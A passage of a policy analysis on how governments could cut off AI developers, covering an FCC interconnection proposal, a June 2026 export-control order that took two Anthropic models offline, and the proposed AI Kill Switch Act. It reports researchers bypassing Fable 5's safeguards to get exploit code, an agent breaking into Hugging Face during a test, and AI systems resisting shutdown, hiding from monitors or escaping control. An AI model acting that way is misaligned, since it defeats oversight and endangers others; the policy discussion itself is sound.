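The FCC's proposal is more recent and does not depend on a state of war. It builds on the Covered List of communications equipment and services that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most entries are equipment, but the list also includes services from several Chinese carriers. On 30 April 2026 the FCC (2026) announced that it had voted unanimously to seek comment on denying listed companies automatic permission to provide telecommunications services within the United States. It was also considering whether to prohibit American carriers from interconnecting with them.

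The full proposal, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), also asks whether carriers should have to stop connecting to any facility that a listed company owns or operates, including data centers and points of presence. This part most resembles an order against an AI campus, because the FCC would be telling carriers not to connect to a particular facility. So far the FCC has only raised the question, and the draft rule attached to the proposal deals with automatic permission and does not cover interconnection.

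### Why losing a license did not disconnect them

The FCC had already refused China Mobile's American subsidiary an international license in 2019 and revoked the licenses of China Telecom Americas, China Unicom Americas, Pacific Networks and ComNet in 2021 and 2022. The courts upheld every revocation that the companies appealed. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Trade Groups Don’t Want Broad Interconnection Ban for Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that China Telecom Americas was still connecting more than 30 American internet providers to China and nearby countries.

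The revocations applied only to services that need permission under section 214 of the Communications Act, so they left such connections in place. These services are telecommunications that a company offers to the public as a common carrier, such as traditional telephone service. Internet access and internet-based calling generally do not need this permission, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List* (2026) explains. A Chinese carrier could therefore lose its permission but keep a point of presence in an American city and continue exchanging internet traffic with other networks there.

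The orders also did not cover the companies' affiliates, which kept their automatic permission to operate within the United States. FCC chairman Brendan Carr has long called their continued operations an "End Run" around the rules.

The FCC is concerned that such a company could copy, disrupt or misroute American traffic. In earlier orders, it found that China Telecom's network had misrouted large amounts of traffic, often for months at a time, and that some of it belonged to the United States government. A network can misroute traffic without a telephone license by sending false route announcements to the networks it connects to.

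### The legal basis for a ban

The FCC would rely mainly on section 201(b) of the Communications Act, which requires carriers' practices to be "just and reasonable". The agency has tentatively concluded that connecting to a company that, for national security reasons, lacks permission would be an unreasonable practice.

One obstacle is section 251(a), which requires telecommunications carriers to interconnect with one another, directly or indirectly. The FCC would read "other telecommunications carriers" as excluding companies that have lost their permission, so no carrier would have a duty to connect to them. It also says that section 251 preserves its powers under section 201. As a fallback, it asks whether it could decline to enforce the duty to interconnect in these cases.

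The United States already uses a similar method against illegal robocalls. When the FCC removes a telephone provider from its Robocall Mitigation Database, other carriers must stop accepting that provider's calls. Its customers' calls then fail to get through even though its equipment still works. The FCC cites this as a model for the interconnection ban, and it is probably the closest American regulation comes to ordering every carrier to cut off one company.

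Extending the method from telephone calls to ordinary internet traffic would be a much bigger step and would face a serious legal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the proposal focuses on agreements between telephone-style carriers and does not identify which internet arrangements it would cover, such as peering, in which two networks exchange their customers' traffic directly. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that broadband internet access is an information service, which keeps it outside the rules for common carriers. Since 2024, courts have also had to interpret such laws themselves rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading.

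The FCC seems aware of the risk. According to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Publishes Domestic 214 Covered-List-Based Revocation NPRM in Federal Register* (2026), the agency added questions to the proposal about its legal authority, how narrow a ban should be and whether to exempt particular points of presence.

### What the carriers object to

American trade groups supported barring the listed companies from selling telecommunications services, Broadband Breakfast reported, but were much less supportive of an interconnection ban. Their main worry was indirect connections. If an American carrier may not connect directly to China Telecom, its traffic can still reach China through a third network, for example in Japan. If the FCC bans that as well, the American carrier has to find out where its partners send traffic and refuse some of it. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry,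 warned that this could end up "effectively walling us off from parts of the world".

INCOMPAS, which represents technology companies and smaller internet providers, argued that a ban would not reduce demand for communication with China. USTelecom asked the FCC to define interconnection first. Groups representing cable companies and rural providers objected to extending the ban to every company under a foreign adversary's control, because their members would have to investigate the private ownership of their business partners.

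China Unicom's American subsidiary told the FCC that Chinese carriers are the main gateways for traffic between China and the United States, according to *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The subsidiary said a blanket ban would fracture an important part of the world's network. China Telecom Americas predicted longer delays and higher undersea cable costs. Both companies want to stay connected, but the point about gateways is reasonable, because cutting off a country's main carriers also cuts off the people and businesses that rely on them.

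This objection would be weaker for an AI campus, which does not normally carry traffic for a whole country, but indirect connections would still be a problem. A ban on direct links to a campus would achieve little if the developer could reach the internet through a cloud company's private network. Banning indirect links as well could force carriers to treat that cloud company as suspect too.

### What the FCC has done since

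The FCC does not appear to have adopted an interconnection ban by early December 2026. The last round of comments was due on 7 July. On 19 November, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American telephone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). This separate measure is aimed at robocalls and espionage and does not require anyone to disconnect a data center. China's commerce ministry objected to it, according to *China has come forward to voice their concerns after FCC's telecom ban* (The News International, 2026).

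*FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026) lists satellite rules, spectrum sharing and limits on the ownership of local broadcasters among the FCC's December votes.

Even if the FCC adopts a ban, it may not take effect quickly. The FCC has asked how long carriers would need to change their networks and contracts. For companies that already have automatic permission, it is considering either a three-step revocation process or a deadline of perhaps six months. Its case against China Unicom Americas began in 2020, led to a revocation in 2022 and ended in an appeals court in 2024. Such delays would give an AI developer ample time to move its customers to other sites.

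### Using these powers against an American developer

The FCC's proposal could affect OpenAI or Anthropic only if the agency first adopted the ban and extended it to internet traffic. A national security agency would then have to decide that the developer's product belonged on the Covered List. The law behind that list covers equipment and services that are essential to advanced communications, and a chatbot is hard to describe that way. The FCC would also have to apply the ban to a company that had never needed its permission to operate. So far, it has justified the idea by pointing to companies that lost or lacked permission for national security reasons.

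The ban could affect foreign developers much sooner. The FCC has asked whether it should also cover unlisted companies that a foreign adversary owns or controls. If the FCC extended the ban to these companies and included data centers, American carriers might have to disconnect a Chinese cloud company's site in California, along with any AI models running there.

The President could use Section 706 without new legislation or rules, but would have to proclaim a war or a threat of war and judge that disconnecting the campus was necessary. An order confined to carriers' equipment would have the best chance in court. Using the power would be most plausible if the developer's systems were already helping an enemy or a foreign government was about to steal a dangerous model over the network, and least plausible as a way to win a dispute over safety testing or a government contract.

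Officials could also ask carriers to disconnect the developer. Some might agree, since they depend on the government for licenses and contracts, but the campus might stay online if even one refused. A carrier that disconnected the developer without an order could be sued for breach of contract, and if officials had threatened the carrier, the developer could sue those officials under the *Vullo* decision.

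Congress could write a law better suited to the problem, and some members have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. The government can also give orders directly to the developer, as it did in June 2026 under its export-control powers.

Indian and British law suggest what a more usable power over carriers might look like. India's rules let senior national and state officials suspend telecommunications in an area during a public emergency or for public safety. Officials must publish their reasons, and a committee reviews each order within days. An order can last at most 15 days, but officials can then issue another. Section 132 of Britain's Communications Act 2003 is better suited to a single target. A minister who reasonably believes it necessary for national security, public safety or public health can have the regulator, Ofcom, suspend or restrict a particular provider's right to run a network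 or service. The power doesn't require a war, and the restriction can last indefinitely. But it applies to communications providers, so the minister would probably have to restrict every carrier serving an AI campus to isolate it.

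## The June 2026 United States order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the United States government had two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, taken offline worldwide in one evening, without involving a carrier. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

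### From the letter to the return of Fable 5

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

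The order required Anthropic to have a license to give foreigners access to the two models, though some early reports called it a ban. Anthropic had no license, so it had to end their access at once. The restriction covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful residents, including some of Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. American customers therefore lost access too, although the order was not aimed at them. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

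Two weeks later, a second letter from Lutnick, dated 26 June, restored some access to Mythos 5 by exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes these exemptions but mistakenly dates the second letter one week after the first. Fable 5 stayed offline. The government thus restored Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards, but only to organizations it trusted, much as Iran let chosen users back online before the general public.

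On 30 June, Lutnick announced that the department had withdrawn the controls on both models after evaluating the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after about 19 days. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back soon afterwards.

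### Why the government did not need a carrier

Anthropic is based in San Francisco, and American courts have power over its managers, bank accounts, contracts and much of its equipment. It also controls access to its models, so once it decided to comply, its staff could turn the models off in every country, including for customers who used them through other companies' clouds.

The government could not have achieved the same result through a carrier, because cutting Anthropic's connections would have taken down all of its models and required the government to find every cable into every data center that ran Fable 5, including some abroad. With the letter, the government could reach all of those sites through one company.

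The order applied even inside Anthropic, whose foreign employees could not lawfully use Mythos 5 until the second letter exempted them, or Fable 5 until the controls ended on 30 June. Cutting a campus's fiber, by contrast, would not have stopped an employee from using the models at a terminal on site. But the order did not require Anthropic to switch off its chips or stop training new models, and American staff could presumably keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in their research.

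Anthropic obeyed the order but thought it was a mistake. It called the dispute a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Complying meant giving up only its two newest models, whereas keeping them running during a court challenge would have put its managers at risk of prosecution while the company was preparing to go public.

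Anthropic had behaved differently in February, when it refused to give the Pentagon a version of its model without guardrails against use in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and the President told federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic stood to lose government business in that dispute, and the demand conflicted with its principles. In June it faced possible criminal penalties, but it could satisfy the government by improving safeguards it already wanted to be strong. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference in its behavior came from the size of the threat and how much from the demand.

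### A doubtful legal basis

The letter relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. The rules let the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

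A more basic question is whether a chatbot's answer counts as an export. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The company has to release the technology itself, however, and a user of Fable 5 receives answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not a release.

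The department could argue that foreigners can extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* replies that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

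The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the question of whether the model had been released, because the user receives the answer. But the letter restricted the two models as a whole and did not mention particular answers or items.

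According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that enforces these rules, later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models and their answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some sanctions.

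The controls ended a week after that lawsuit began, far sooner than a court would normally decide such a case. Because Anthropic chose to comply first and negotiate, the government got what it wanted from an order that a court might have struck down. A company that expected a longer or more damaging restriction would have had more reason to ask a judge to suspend it.

### The dispute over the security risk

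The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They phrased their prompts in a way that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. The article reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full cyberattack abilities. Officials had reportedly told Anthropic that the release would be the first test of a 2 June executive order on advanced AI, and they thought the company had dismissed their concerns.

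Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and revealed no capability that other models lacked. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that the company tested on the exploit, including its small model Haiku 4.5, reproduced it. The company said no one had found a universal jailbreak, which would bypass the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. It also said that it and outside testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release.

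The two sides also disagreed about what happened on the day of the order. One person familiar with the calls told Fox Business that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was supposedly at a wellness retreat and unreachable. A source close to the company denied this and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source added that the first call included no technical details, only a request to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes. If so, the government asked before it issued the order but gave Anthropic very little time to examine the problem.

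Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow technical question. It named the models it tested, so other researchers could repeat the comparison, while the officials gave no comparable detail. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had an interest in minimizing the problem, and its first statement mentioned only minor vulnerabilities, not the exploit code that it acknowledged on 30 June.

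The officials' concern could still have been reasonable. Outsiders had found a bypass within three days of the release, and the government could not be sure that the next one would be equally harmless. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. These are good reasons for quickly retesting the safeguards, but weaker ones for cutting off British hospitals and American programmers, particularly if people could do the same things with models that stayed online.

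### What Anthropic agreed to

The most concrete change was a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also block more harmless coding and debugging requests.

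Anthropic made four broader commitments as well:

- give selected government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they can test both before a broad release;
- promptly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and let them test the fixes;
- set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests;
- work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

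It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft's criteria are how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it.

The order can't be credited with all of these commitments. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and it said that some of the commitments reflected that work. They are also voluntary. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the 26 June letter as saying that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. The department restored some access in the same letter, which suggests that the commitments helped persuade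 it to do so.

Like the settlements that Italy and South Korea reached with AI developers, this one let the company keep selling the same model after changing how it operated. Anthropic did not have to abandon Mythos 5, hand over its weights or stop training a successor. The June episode is therefore good evidence that a home government can win moderate changes within three weeks, but little evidence about whether a developer would accept a permanent ban on its best model.

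The order may also have made other developers more cooperative. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) notes that OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models for the government, at officials' insistence, before releasing them widely in July. The 2 June executive order might have led to the same preview without any action against Anthropic, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that officials considered uncooperative.

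### The cost to customers and allies

Customers had no warning. A business that had built Fable 5 into its software had to find and replace every call to the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to look for indirect uses, check whether foreign employees or contractors had access, and keep records of when use stopped. Moving to Opus 4.8 was easier than moving to another company's model, but a task that only Fable 5 could do reliably would have had to wait.

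Fable 5 was also more restricted when it returned. Some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks. CyberScoop expected the new safeguards to make it even harder to use for defensive security work. So the order had a lasting downside for some of the people the government was presumably trying to protect.

The partners using Mythos 5 to find and fix vulnerabilities lost all access to it for two weeks. Axios reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world and left them uncertain about future access. The 26 June exemptions were for a set of American organizations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when the controls on everyone else ended.

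A foreign government that relies on an American model could reasonably conclude that it needs an alternative. Even with a good contract with Anthropic and no dispute with the United States, it could lose access because of a report it has never seen. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that such restrictions give other countries strong reasons to develop their own advanced models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. Chinese models with published weights are an obvious substitute, because a government that already has a copy can keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington decides.

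But these are predictions about what governments will do, and governments may care more about having better models than about reliable access. A country can also keep using Claude while arranging a backup. There is no clear sign yet that many foreign customers left Anthropic because of the order. In an 18 June letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress said the action raised questions about American competitiveness and the future of advanced AI development.

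### How much revenue was at risk?

The latest figure for Anthropic's annual revenue rate is about $81 billion as of 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate projects a full year's revenue from a shorter recent period. Dividing by 365 gives the amount that would be exposed if the government took every Anthropic model offline:

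$81 billion ÷ 365 = about $222 million a day

Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue run rate at more than $65 billion at the end of July, or about $178 million a day. At that rate, a complete loss of service for 19 days would have cost Anthropic about $3.4 billion, though the company was smaller in June.

The actual loss was almost certainly much smaller, because only two models went offline. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have depended on it yet. Subscribers kept paying for their plans, and businesses that pay by the token could send the same work to Opus 4.8. If the two models would have brought in a quarter of the company's revenue, and half of that moved to its other models, the loss would have been about $22 million a day, or a little over $400 million in all. Both assumptions are guesses, and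 either could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A long and complete cutoff would be far more dangerous. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. Spread evenly from November 2026, that is about $300 million a day, which is more than its current daily revenue. The payments will probably start smaller and grow, and the company expects its revenue to grow too. Still, a company with obligations this large could not go without customers for many months, so the threat of a complete cutoff would put much more pressure on it than the June order did.

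### Could coercion cost the state the lab it wants to control?

Hallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a government that pushes too hard could damage the company whose technology it wants. The essay draws on experience on the technical side of a leading AI company. It responds to the February dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon and predates the June order.

Hallard compares AI developers with the steel mills that the American government has directed in past emergencies. A steel mill's equipment and methods keep working under new management. An AI developer also needs a small number of researchers whose judgment nobody can write down or transfer. Many of them are rich, care about how the company uses AI, and can move to a rival because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. The government can take over the board, but it cannot make these people work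 hard.

The essay imagines the government first demanding an existing model on its own terms, then the latest one, and finally a new version without the refusals the company had trained into its models. The company delivers, but slowly. Staff stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and the remaining teams lose time reorganizing.

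Investors then notice the political risk and the company's valuation falls, which makes it harder to raise money for the computing it has already promised to buy. Customers leave as its models fall behind, and the company loses usage data that would have helped it train better ones. Its programmers also have weaker models to help them build the next generation. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer among the leaders.

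Little of this seems to have happened after June. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which began the day Fable 5 returned, and was profitable on an adjusted basis (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Its annualized revenue rose by about a quarter between the end of July and the end of October. The company warned of a sharp slowdown in growth (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*), but this does not mean that customers were avoiding it because of the order. On 2 November Anthropic, which had amended its prospectus, was still moving toward a share sale on the Nasdaq exchange.

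Hallard was partly right about investors. The forecasting company FutureSearch had estimated that the order would delay Anthropic's share sale and, in the worst scenarios, reduce its value. After the controls ended, FutureSearch's pessimistic valuation recovered from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, and it judged that half to three-quarters of the downside had gone. These are one forecaster's estimates rather than market prices, but they suggest that a short restriction can leave some financial risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of similar future actions and lasting harm to its reputation.

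The effect on researchers is harder to judge. Hallard expects that the government will not see the first slowdown and that staff will barely notice it, so the lack of obvious damage within a few months is weak evidence against Hallard's argument. The order did put pressure on foreign employees, whom Hallard thinks a government could alienate especially easily. But the second letter restored their access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and the controls on Fable 5 ended four days later.

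The June order was also a mild test of Hallard's prediction, which concerns demands that employees find objectionable, such as the Pentagon's in February, followed by growing state control of the company. The order lasted 19 days and led to changes that many of Anthropic's safety researchers might have supported anyway. The episode shows that a government can use limited pressure without wrecking a leading developer, but not how much more pressure the company could take.

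Hallard also says the argument may weaken if AI systems take over more of the research. The company would then depend on fewer people who can leave, and the government can control a dozen executives more easily than hundreds of researchers. A patient government might then get control without the company losing its lead.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to provide for shutdown orders, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), on 23 July 2026. Their announcement also cited the June order, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

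The Secretary of Homeland Security would have the power to issue an order, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsors' text, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), requires the Secretary first to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. This means one of the following, outside structured testing:

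- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down;
- the system escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal its developer did not intend or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

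The Secretary could then order a proportionate response, from suspending some users to shutting the system down. The developer would have to preserve the weights and system records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. Officials could inspect its sites to check. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the request, so even a developer with a good case could have its system offline for days.

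The bill covers a system if the computing used to develop it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 had no revenue in 2025 because it did not exist then, so Anthropic might argue that the bill did not cover it in June 2026. A court might instead count revenue from the company's earlier models, and the Secretary could update the definitions by rule.

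Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is about 9% of Anthropic's daily revenue at the October rate, so a company that wanted to keep all of its models online could be better off paying it, at least for a while. The Secretary could impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, so a court order, which the bill lets the Attorney General seek, would probably force compliance faster.

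The bill probably would not have authorized the June order. The Amazon researchers deliberately bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model did not cause a disaster, hide from its monitors or pursue a goal of its own. The government would have needed either a broader definition or another law.

The bill also has a gap for internal systems. Two days before it was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes both structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The bill's definition of red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack, requires a controlled environment, so the government could argue that an agent attacking another company's computers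 is no longer in a controlled test. But OpenAI had been using an unreleased model, and the government would find it harder to show that this model was offered to customers.

The second exclusion matters more for a government worried about research. A developer could withdraw its best model from the market, or never release it, and use it only to build the next one. The bill would not cover that model, even if it were more dangerous than any model the public could use.

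At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January, which left only a few weeks in December. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Lieu would be in a better position to promote it there, because House Democrats have elected him to lead their caucus.

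### When a network cutoff would still matter

If Anthropic had refused the June order, the government would probably have gone to court first, rather than to a network carrier. It could have asked a judge for an order against the company's managers and prosecuted them if they disobeyed. It could also have put pressure on the companies that rent Anthropic most of its computing, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. These companies can switch off the machines, which would stop both research and service to customers, and each has licenses or government contracts to protect.

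Cutting the network might be useful during the hours before officials could get into the buildings or a cloud company could act. It would be most useful if someone was copying a dangerous model out of a data center, because a few minutes could matter. But cutting the network would also disconnect the developer's safer models, and perhaps other companies' systems in the same building.

A developer might also want to comply but be unable to. Attackers could take over its systems, or its engineers could lose remote access, as Facebook's did in 2021. An AI system could interfere with commands to shut it down. The Kill Switch Act lists that interference as an incident, but the government's remedy would be another order to the same developer. The bill gives the government no new power over carriers, landlords or electric utilities.

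In such a case, someone outside the developer's systems would have to act. Disconnecting the fiber would keep the model from sending out copies or receiving instructions while leaving the machines on, so investigators could examine their memory. Cutting the power would stop the model but lose that information. If the model was already attacking something inside the building, or continued dangerous research without outside connections, officials would have to cut the power.

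Whether carriers would have to help is much less certain, because an emergency inside one company might not amount to the threat of war that section 706 requires. Carriers could disconnect the site voluntarily, especially if the developer asked them to. A developer that had lost control of its systems would have good reason to ask. Developers could also arrange for this in advance through their contracts with carriers.

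A network cutoff would remain one of the few options against a foreign developer. Washington could send DeepSeek the same letter it sent Anthropic, but DeepSeek's managers and main operations are in China, and the company might ignore it. American carriers could then block DeepSeek's service for users in the United States, but not the copies of its models that Americans run themselves.
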